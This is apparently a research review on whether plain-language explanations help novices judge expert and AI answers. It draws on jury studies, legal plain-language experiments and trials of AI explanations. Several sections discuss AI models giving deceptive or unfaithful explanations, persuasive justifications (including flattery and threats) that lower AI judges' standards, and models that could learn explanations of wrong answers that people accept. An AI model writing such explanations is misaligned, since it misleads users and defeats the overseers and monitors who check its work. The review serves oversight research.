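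Just offering the original is less reliable, because most people won't look at it. In two of the three experiments by August and colleagues, fewer than one in five readers asked for the original paper. In the third, about half did. Simplicity did not affect these requests consistently. With the science writer's summaries, readers who knew only a little about the topic asked for the paper less often after the simplest version than after the hardest. With the full-length GPT-3.5 summaries, people new to the topic asked for it more often after the simplest version, so leaving out less does not seem to have made them think they had the whole story.

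### Checks for lost content

Software can also compare the two versions. In Google's system, one model breaks the original into separate claims, matches each with a passage in the simplified text, and lists any claims that appear only in the simplified text. It then scores eight types of error, including missing claims, lost nuance and invented facts. Google used these scores over 824 rounds to improve the instructions for the model that simplifies the text.

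How well this protects content depends on the size of the penalty for each error. The system gives every text a readability score from 1 to 10, then subtracts 0.2 points for each missing claim and 0.1 for each lost specific detail. One extra point of readability therefore makes up for five missing claims or ten lost details. Guidroz and colleagues say they set the weights by judgment. These weights may be sensible for ordinary web readers, but someone designing the system for evaluators would want much larger penalties for omissions.

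The faithfulness test that Chan and colleagues used checks whether the source supports each claim in the summary. It catches claims that are invented or broader than the source supports, but a summary that omits every limitation can still get a perfect score. Finding omissions requires starting from the source and checking what the summary leaves out. Google's check compares the two texts in both directions.

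Guo and colleagues tested ten standard automatic scores, and only one, QAEval, significantly predicted how well readers understood a summary. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and tests whether a model can answer them from the summary, so it can detect when an answer is missing. Scores that count shared words, such as ROUGE and BLEU, did not predict comprehension.

The best results come from making the model work in small steps. GPT-3.5 produced the summaries that kept 98% of the information when it was given one sentence at a time and told to explain every detail. Zyskind had each model judge whether the question was open and, as a separate step, check the cited papers, then assembled the results into an answer with a fixed format. This raised the share of GPT-6-Astra's answers that clearly reported that a question was open from 8% to 95%, and all six systems improved. Models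 can apparently catch most of their own overstatements if checking is a separate task. This may explain why asking for accuracy in the writing prompt helped so little in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, although the models and tasks were different.

These checks can make a plain version match the expert version, but they don't catch the expert's own errors. A faithful simplification of the wrong 90% answer to the screening question would pass all of them. And when an AI system writes its explanation in plain language from the start, there is no expert version to compare it with. A developer could at least make the comparison possible by asking the system for a technical answer first and then a plain version.

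## Courts, where lay people already judge experts

Jurors also have to judge experts without hearing both a technical and a plain version of the same testimony, but they often hear a second expert who disagrees with the first. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, cite a survey of 529 civil trials in which 86% included expert testimony and 57% had opposing experts from the same general field. Each side's lawyer questions its own expert, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines that expert, looking for weaknesses. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, quotes Judge Learned Hand's 1901 complaint that jurors need an expert because they lack the relevant knowledge, and so are in no position to choose between two who disagree.

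The right verdict is seldom known, so researchers have assessed juries by asking judges how they would have decided the same cases. In the best-known study, judges agreed with the jury in 78% of trials, and later research found that they disagreed about as often in simple trials as in complex ones. These results are mildly reassuring, but only about 7% of US federal judges majored in science or technology at college, so judges may make the same mistakes as juries about scientific evidence.

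### What an opposing expert adds

The opposing side can supply a qualification that the first expert left out. Hans describes an asbestos trial in which the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis is a progressive disease. It progresses differently in different people, but the defense called no one to explain this. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected.

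An opposing expert can also just make jurors stricter. In an experiment by Levett and Kovera that Hans reviews, people read testimony based on good or poor research, with or without an opposing expert. They could tell the good research from the poor to some extent, but the opposing expert made them more skeptical of both without making them better at telling the two apart. In an earlier experiment, cross-examination did not help students notice poor research either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that opposing experts and cross-examination help only sometimes.

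### Difficult testimony and the expert's status

Cooper and colleagues tested whether jurors who can't follow an expert fall back on credentials. They showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a civil trial, based on real cases, in which a worker blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. The worker's expert spoke in either simple or complex language and had either strong credentials (degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer) or more modest ones. The company's expert was always hard to follow and highly credentialed. The trial included no cross-examination, and jurors gave their verdicts without deliberating.

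| Worker's expert | Jurors | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex language, strong credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex language, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Simple language, strong credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Simple language, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

With complex testimony, strong credentials nearly doubled the jurors' estimate. With simple testimony, they gave no advantage, and the expert with modest credentials did slightly but not significantly better. Overall, about 75% of jurors sided with the worker after complex testimony and 73% after simple testimony. Simple language changed which expert jurors believed, but there is no sign here that it made them more willing to accept a claim, as it did in Scharrer's experiments.

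This is a small experiment, and its statistics are weaker than they appear. The first two verdict percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. A standard test (Fisher's exact) on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18, not the 0.001 that Cooper and colleagues report. The probability estimates show a much clearer interaction, but the analysis treats the 54 jurors as independent even though they watched in only 19 groups.

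It's also unclear whether jurors relied on credentials because they failed to understand. They averaged 7.27 out of 10 on true-or-false questions about the trial, with no difference between the versions, though the test may have been too easy to detect a difference. Perhaps an impressive résumé and impressive words together were persuasive in themselves.

Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the simple and complex testimony to be equivalent. In the sample that Cooper and colleagues print, however, both versions report disease in rats, mice and monkeys, but only the simple version also reports it in humans. Unless the complex testimony mentioned humans elsewhere, that is a serious difference in a trial about whether PCBs made a man ill.

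The best support for the result comes from the same research project. NSF, the US science agency that funded it, reported that both pay and credentials affected jurors' views of an expert, and that complex testimony magnified these effects. Hans describes contrary evidence from real juries, in a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Only 5.8% of their 257 questions to experts were about credentials or experience, and a third were about causes. The jurors were evidently trying to follow the science. But a juror impressed by an expert's credentials has little reason to ask about them, so these questions can't show how much credentials influenced the jurors.

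Even if plain language makes people rely less on status, they will judge better only if the arguments are a better guide than status. Cooper and colleagues gave both experts the same arguments, so any effect of credentials looks like a mistake. Outside the experiment, a well-qualified expert is presumably right more often than a poorly qualified one, which is why Goldman counts credentials among the novice's evidence.

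### What jurors misunderstood about DNA

The most detailed study of jurors' comprehension is Dann, Hans and Kaye's *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (2004). They recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware, formed them into 60 juries and showed them a video of a robbery trial. Two hairs from the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers and can share with many others. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005), the prosecution's expert estimated that six local men outside the defendant's maternal line would match, while the defense's expert estimated 57.

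Jurors learned the biology well. After deliberating, 90% worked out that a half-brother who shared only the defendant's father couldn't be the source of the hairs, although neither the experts nor the lawyers had pointed this out. They did much worse at judging what the match proved:

| Statement (all false) | Rejected before deliberation | Rejected after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents | 84% | 89% |
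| The DNA evidence is irrelevant because many others could be the source | 51% | 51% |
| The DNA evidence shows about a 1% chance that someone else did it | 43% | 32% |

The last statement is the "prosecutor's fallacy". It confuses the chance that an innocent man would match with the chance that a matching man is innocent, the same kind of mistake as the 90% answer to the screening question. If six men match and nothing else points to the defendant, the chance that he is the source is one in six. Counts of people seemed to make the mistake obvious in the screening example, but about half of these jurors accepted the statement even after hearing counts from both experts. Dann and colleagues point out that some may have reached 1% legitimately by combining the match with the other evidence, so the number who made the mistake is unknown.

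Deliberation raised jurors' scores on the basic facts from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8, but made jurors less likely to reject the fallacy. This may be because "there's only a 1% chance it was someone else" is easier to repeat in a jury room than the rebuttal.

The juries had different combinations of four aids: taking notes, sending questions to an expert, a checklist of the issues, and a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. Jurors liked the aids, and 90% of those with notebooks called them at least somewhat helpful. But the effects were small, and education made more difference than any aid. After deliberation, average scores were 5.77 with no aids, 5.44 with notes alone and 6.14 with all four, and no group scored significantly higher than the one without aids. Jurors with notebooks did score significantly higher than all those without them combined. In a later summary, Hans says notebooks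 and checklists improved performance, which is true of some comparisons but not of the most direct one.

None of the aids simplified the testimony itself. Some juries complained of "technical overload" on matters that neither side disputed, and the researchers recommended cutting such detail. A lawyer can cut it fairly safely because the opposing side will object if it matters.

### Instructions rewritten in plain language

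Before jurors deliberate, the judge explains the law they must apply. Researchers can measure comprehension properly here because there is a right answer. Randall (2019) quotes one California instruction: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." *Tackling Legalese* (2014) gives the version that replaced it in 2003: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." The new sentence keeps everything a juror needs.

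Steele and Thornburg (1988), in *Jury Instructions*, review the early experiments. Charrow and Charrow, in 1979, had 35 people called for jury service paraphrase 14 standard instructions. They identified the constructions that caused trouble, such as multiple negatives and misplaced phrases, removed them, and tested the new versions on 48 other people. Comprehension rose by 35% overall, and it improved even for instructions about difficult concepts. Elwork, Alfini and Sales, who tested 314 people in *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982), and Steele and Thornburg themselves found larger relative gains in most of their tests:

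| Test | Standard instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Elwork and colleagues: answers about a murder case | 51% correct | 80% correct, after two rewrites |
| Elwork and colleagues: answers about a burglary case | 65% correct | 80% correct |
| Elwork and colleagues: jurors questioned after a verdict | 40% correct | 78% correct |
| Steele and Thornburg: legal points paraphrased | 13% correct | 24% correct |

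Scores in Steele and Thornburg's study were low partly because people heard each instruction once, with no case to apply it to. Two lawyers with no special training in linguistics rewrote the instructions.

In an earlier experiment by Elwork's group, people who heard the standard instructions understood the law no better than people who heard none. They also made more mistakes in applying the law to the facts than people who heard the rewritten version. This is some of the clearest evidence that plain wording can improve lay people's judgments as well as their understanding. But jurors take the judge's instruction as true and use it to judge the case, whereas a novice evaluator has to judge whether an AI system's explanation is itself true.

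### Hard wording and hard ideas

In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) tested a defense that lawyers sometimes give for their style, that legal ideas are difficult and need special language. They compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, about 10 million words in total. Contracts had much higher rates of rare words, passive verbs, unusual capitals and center-embedded clauses, in which one clause interrupts another. In two experiments with 184 people, readers remembered and understood less of passages with these features than of passages without them, and center-embedding harmed memory most.

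An invented example shows why removing it need not cost anything:

> The lessee, unless the lessor, who must reply within ten days, objects in writing, may sublet the flat.

> The tenant may sublet the flat unless the landlord objects in writing. The landlord must reply within ten days.

The plain version keeps every condition, because the rare words had exact everyday equivalents (MIT News gives "lessor" and "landlord" as a pair from the research) and the interrupting clause became its own sentence. Plain language helps specialists too. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* covers a follow-up study with 105 US attorneys, and MIT News reports that they overwhelmingly preferred plain English.

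In *Even laypeople use legalese* (2024), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson asked lay people to write laws and unofficial texts about equally complex matters. The laws were more convoluted, perhaps because people use that style to signal authority. If so, requiring plain language would remove another cue of status as well as an obstacle to understanding.

Plain language helps less when the idea itself is hard. The prosecutor's fallacy is usually stated in ordinary words, as is the 90% answer to the screening question, but many jurors in the DNA study apparently still missed the mistake.

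### Court opinions simplified by AI

In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to summarize 15 prominent US Supreme Court decisions at a seventh-grade reading level. People who read these summaries answered basic factual questions better than people who read summaries by legal experts. They also rated the AI summaries higher, especially if they had less formal education. A legal professional read all the summaries and judged them faithful, though Ash and colleagues acknowledge that simplification made them somewhat less precise.

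The researchers told GPT-4 to write from the majority's perspective and to "persuade a reader to agree with the logic and conclusion". They added this because earlier summaries sometimes introduced counterarguments that were not in the opinion. Leaving out such counterarguments makes sense in a summary meant to report what the court decided, but it deprives readers of the best available help in deciding whether the court was right. Like the other comprehension trials, the experiment didn't test whether readers would notice a weak step in the reasoning.

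### From witnesses to AI systems

The research on instructions and contracts should apply fairly well to AI. Long, interrupted sentences are hard to follow whoever writes them, and an AI system can avoid them without dropping any content.

If difficult language makes people fall back on status, it may harm evaluators of AI more than jurors. Credentials can help a juror decide which of two human experts to believe. But an AI system has the same reputation when it is right as when it is wrong, so its reputation can't help evaluators tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The evidence that difficult language has this effect comes mainly from one small experiment, in which neither verdict was known to be right.

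Courts also have protections that a person reading a chatbot's answer usually lacks. A judge can exclude unsound testimony, the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to find mistakes, and jurors can pool what they know. AI debate, which resembles a trial, is meant to supply such an opponent.

The most important difference between expert witnesses and AI models is how they learn to explain. An expert witness may testify in only a few dozen trials, and each verdict depends on much besides the testimony, so the witness learns little about which explanations worked. Developers can train a model on many thousands of human approvals of individual answers. A witness who is wrong will usually explain the mistaken belief the same way as any other. A model trained on approvals could learn which explanations of wrong answers people accept, and a plain-language requirement would then give it practice at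 writing them plainly.

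## People judging AI answers with a single explanation

Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets one answer and one explanation of why it is right, whereas a juror usually hears from a lawyer trying to show that the expert is wrong.

To test whether plain language helps here, a researcher could collect right and wrong AI answers, explain each in both plain and technical words, give novices one version at random, and compare how well they tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) with each version. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Most studies compare an explanation with no explanation, or one kind of explanation with another, so the evidence about wording is indirect.

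### The nearest tests of wording

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a language model tried to correct people's misconceptions about money. The researchers pitched its arguments at each person's self-reported level of sophistication, or at least three levels above or below it. Arguments below the person's level moved beliefs 28.65 points less toward the correct view than matched arguments did, while arguments above it worked about as well as matched ones. Simpler arguments were therefore not more persuasive, contrary to what the easiness effect would suggest. But the model argued for correct views, so the experiment can't show whether simple wording would also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

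*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. It suggests one possible reason is that lay people sometimes take complexity as a sign of quality, and proposes repeating the test with texts of equal complexity.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how AI models had reached their predictions, with and without a plain-language explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. A statistical analysis suggested that trust rose partly because people felt they understood more. The AI models were the same either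 way, so they had not become more trustworthy. The researchers did not test whether people had learned anything or could spot a bad prediction.

A plain-language requirement may also fail to produce plain explanations. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers were given a policy requiring them to explain an AI system in clear and accessible language. The researchers judged 88% of the developers' solutions likely to be incomprehensible to users without machine learning expertise, and stricter enforcement did not fix this. Many explanations used terms such as "confusion matrix". Some developers tried to use plain words, but used them to explain technical concepts that patients probably didn't need to know. A language model would use plain words more easily, but it could also explain concepts that readers don't need.

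### One answer shown in five ways

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people answers that they probably could not check. They recruited high school graduates online, with 25 in each of five groups, and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had got four of the eight right. Participants earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Depending on their group, they saw:

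- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's raw reasoning
- the answer with a short, clear summary of that reasoning, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct, written by another model, DeepSeek V3
- the answer with V3's arguments both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted (H). They don't report the share of wrong answers accepted (F), but half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, which means F = 1 + H − 2 × accuracy. For the one-sided explanation, F is 1 + 0.750 − 2 × 0.583, or about 58%. The last three columns below are calculated from their figures.

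| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Raw reasoning | 60.4% | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

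Another of their tables gives slightly different shares of wrong answers accepted (54.2%, 51.0%, 58.0%, 54.0% and 46.9%, in the same order). On those figures, only the one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers than no explanation did.

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against an answer improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures give stronger evidence that the first two are persuasive than that they are uninformative. Both made people more willing to accept answers, as the lower values of c show. But people who saw the raw reasoning accepted 15 more of every hundred right answers and only about two more of every hundred wrong ones. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was as high as that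 of people who saw both sides. The one-sided explanation also increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

They also say that explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their results this was highest for people who saw the answer alone (47.3%) and between 40.9% and 43.9% for everyone else. The explanations did change how many errors got through. For an evaluator whose job is to catch errors, letting through 58 in a hundred is worse than letting through 47.

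Nearly all of these differences, and possibly all, could be due to chance. Each group judged fewer than a hundred wrong answers, so a difference between two groups in the share accepted is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and the largest difference in the table is 11 points. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers with the raw reasoning and the one-sided explanation would pass a standard significance test, and then only barely. Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat each person's eight judgments as independent and half the problems were the same for everybody. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests of these comparisons. They would have needed about 110 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 54% to 60%.

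Participants who said they could not solve a problem are the most like novice evaluators. On those problems, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation, about 57% with either the summary or the arguments for and against, and 58.9% with the raw reasoning. When people said they knew the answer, they did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with the arguments for and against (61.5%), though these subgroups are even smaller.

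### What the readable summary left out

The raw reasoning and its summary are the closest this experiment comes to an expert version and a plain version, although the summary still contained mathematics. People were about four points less accurate with the summary, which could easily be chance. In one problem that Palod and colleagues print in full, R1 proposed a symmetry rule to simplify an integral, then derived the rule from scratch to check whether it always held. The summary states the rule without the derivation, so someone reading only the summary could not have noticed a mistake in the derivation.

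People did not enjoy reading the raw reasoning. They said 56.5% of the time that it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided explanation. When they found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

Some of that suspicion was justified. The published percentages imply that about 56% of the answers were wrong when people found the raw reasoning unhelpful, and about 45% when they found it helpful. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but it suggests a drawback to rewriting for clarity. If wrong answers tend to come with muddled reasoning, a clear summary removes a warning sign.

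### Arguments for and against in one explanation

Palod and colleagues asked V3 why an answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect, without telling it whether the answer was correct. People who read these reasons seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming more lenient. By contrast, the opposing experts in Levett and Kovera's mock trial only made jurors more skeptical of both good and bad research.

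The arguments against an answer help only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong. R1's answer to the integral was right, and V3's arguments against it were mistakes that somebody *could* make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result. For the wrong answer to the screening question, V3 might have objected that the explanation ignores healthy people who test positive. A novice might give that specific objection more weight than a list of things that can go wrong in any calculation. But a model that can't find the error in a wrong answer can offer only the generic list, so its arguments will look the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

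Here one model wrote both sides and gained nothing by winning, unlike in debate, where two AIs compete to convince the judge.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

The best argument that easy explanations help comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They reject the idea that people follow wrong advice because of an unavoidable bias. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile when

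p × b > k

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, b is the value of catching a mistake and k is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and catching a mistake is worth a dollar, people should check when the effort seems worth less than 20 cents to them. If the AI improves until it is wrong one time in a hundred, they should check only when the effort is worth less than a cent. So the better an AI system gets, the cheaper checking has to become for people to keep doing it.

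Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier studies found so little benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. In one kind of study, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as answering the question themselves, so they either ignored the explanation or trusted the AI.

They tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Finding a route through a large maze is slow because it means exploring many dead ends, but checking a proposed route is much quicker because one only has to see whether it runs into a wall. Explanations made people follow wrong advice less often in harder mazes but made no difference in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier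 to understand, and people also followed wrong advice less when they earned more for being right. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on those for harder mazes.

This supports plain language, but only where a text that is easier to read is also easier to check. In a maze, a route that is easier to follow is always easier to check, because readers check it by following it. Of the two plain versions of the right answer to the screening question, only the one that counts sick and healthy people among 1,000 makes the answer easier to check. The exam problems in the experiment by Palod and colleagues were at the opposite extreme from the maze, since someone who can't do the mathematics can't check it, however hard they try.

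Explanations also helped with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports these scores for people who received an AI's prediction with different kinds of support:

| Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's estimated probabilities | 47.0% |
| Prediction alone | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
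| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

The AI was right 60% of the time. People who read its explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, so they did better than they would have by always following it. Even if everyone who failed to recover had accepted the wrong answer, d′ would be about 1.2, far higher than in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. People who read the explanations also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so in this case their ratings were a good guide to how well the explanations helped them.

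The effort of checking may be the reason. If an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, a careful reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. The study seems to have been small, though, since its reported effect size implies only about 80 to 90 participants in the four groups. People still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has a more typical result. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). Overall, people relied on the advice more appropriately, but according to the paper, this is not evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

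### Quoting the evidence

An AI system can also make checking easier by showing its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and asked them to decide whether to use each verdict or do more research. Four of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarized the evidence, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

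One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI called the claim false, and its explanation quoted one of the documents: "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less". Readers could check this in the document, which was on the same screen.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
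| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and d′ (calculated here from the published percentages) was almost identical in all three groups. Sun (2026) reprints the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and presents it as evidence on how explanations and evidence help people check an AI's verdicts.

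Explanations that quote the evidence did not clearly make people rely on more wrong verdicts, which is reassuring, but the study can't rule out harm. People who read reasons for the verdict relied on wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than people who read no explanation, and the true difference could be as large as 12. The study also can't show that the quotations protected people, because every group had access to the evidence. The explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. This did no obvious harm here, but it might if an explanation quoted its sources selectively.

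Where the evidence appears seems to strongly affect whether people open it. Almost two-thirds of these participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that people in earlier studies followed links to outside pages only 10–28% of the time.

In one of those earlier studies, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made 308 people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the system listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and plain wording might make contradictions easier to see. But if a model writes the plain version, it could remove the contradiction while tidying up the text.

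### Explanations of wrong answers

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations written to mislead. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their ratings. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

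When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and by another 0.32 if the AI gave a reason. When it called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and by another 0.72 with a reason. Wrong explanations also changed people's minds more than honest ones, though Danry and colleagues had not planned that comparison. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant.

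Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ in length or reading level, so a rule about readability would have let both through. Even the researchers' checks seem to have failed at least once. They give "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement, supported by an "honest" explanation about matte black paint. The "deceptive" explanation correctly says that black boxes are bright orange so that searchers can find them after a crash. Both explanations are in plain language, and rereading them would not reveal which one is right.

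Plain wording could still help readers catch deceptive explanations that are logically invalid, meaning that the conclusion would not follow even if the stated reason were true. These explanations were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines. A reader who can follow the words is more likely to notice that the reason doesn't support the conclusion. But a capable model can avoid this mistake by inventing a reason that would support it.

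Novices seem especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 medical students early in their training. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. Students who read misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, so no one could have used their confidence to decide which diagnoses to recheck.

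*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar difference between people with and without experience of AI. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, people without experience switched to its suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced participants more often (59.0%) than text did. Plain-language explanations may therefore be the riskiest format for inexperienced people, even though they are meant to help them.

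Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, especially when explanations are longer. Plain-language versions that keep everything in the original tend to be long, so they could add to this overestimation.

But in the same research, when Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" is plain language, so a plain-language requirement could include using it when the model's confidence is low.

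### AI judges in place of novices

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, which may be one reason nobody has run the test comparing plain with technical wording. A researcher could run it in an afternoon with AI judges if the judges made the same mistakes as novices.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images such as medical scans and charts. Each judge saw the same answers with and without an explanation. Adding an ordinary justification changed the average results as follows:

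| | No explanation | With a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The judges' acceptance threshold fell by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in d′. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Explanations that used persuasion techniques, such as flattery and threats, had about the same effect as ordinary ones.

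This looks a lot like what happened to people in several of the experiments above. In the study by Palod and colleagues, for example, one-sided explanations lowered the threshold by 0.26. But there are good reasons not to treat AI judges as substitutes for novices:

- The judges could see the image and, unlike novice evaluators, many could answer the questions themselves. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly without help, yet persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.
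- They differed widely from each other. Open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation, while two of the six commercial models rejected more.
- They may respond to different cues. Generic text that gave no reason for the answer made the judges slightly stricter, whereas irrelevant neuroscience makes people rate explanations higher.

Cai and colleagues had four human annotators check only that the questions were sound and the explanations readable, and did not ask people to judge the same answers.

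AI judges can also miss errors that human experts catch. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models judge analyses of possible security flaws in computer code, written by three other AI models. The AI judges were given the correct answers but labeled only four of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For the analyses written by one model, a second human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the human labels, while the AI judges hardly agreed with them at all.

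A sensible compromise would be to use AI judges to narrow down possible wordings and then test the most promising few on people. Researchers would first need to give AI judges and people the same explanations and check whether the same wordings mislead both.

### Explanations that don't report the model's reasons

A faithful explanation describes what led the model to its answer. The one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment could not have done this, because V3 wrote them to justify answers that R1 had given. Yet participants rated them the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and rated R1's own reasoning the least helpful. Sun similarly warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision, which may give people unjustified confidence.

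Rewriting an unfaithful explanation in plain language cannot make it faithful. Suppose someone tells an AI system that their doctor put the chance of disease at 90%, and the system answers "90%" because of that remark. Its explanation mentions only that the test detects 90 of every 100 sick people. A plain-language version will also leave out the doctor's estimate. To check whether the remark influenced the answer, the user could ask again without it and see whether the answer changes.

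Evaluators don't always need a faithful explanation. A route through a maze or the arithmetic about 1,000 people is right or wrong however the AI arrived at it. Faithfulness matters when evaluators can't check the argument and take it as an accurate account of the system's reasons. It also matters when they use one explanation to decide whether to trust the system's later answers, since an AI that repeats what people tell it may happen to be right this time.

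Faithfulness is not enough either, because an explanation can accurately report a model's reasoning when that reasoning is wrong. In their study of security flaws, Li and colleagues altered the activity inside the model that was linked to identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with five to 11 for random alterations. That is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the verdict, yet the AI judges could not reliably tell good analyses from bad. One analysis claimed that certain hidden characters would make a program reserve too little memory. All three judges accepted this, but the program reserved enough memory because the functions involved all stop at the same character.

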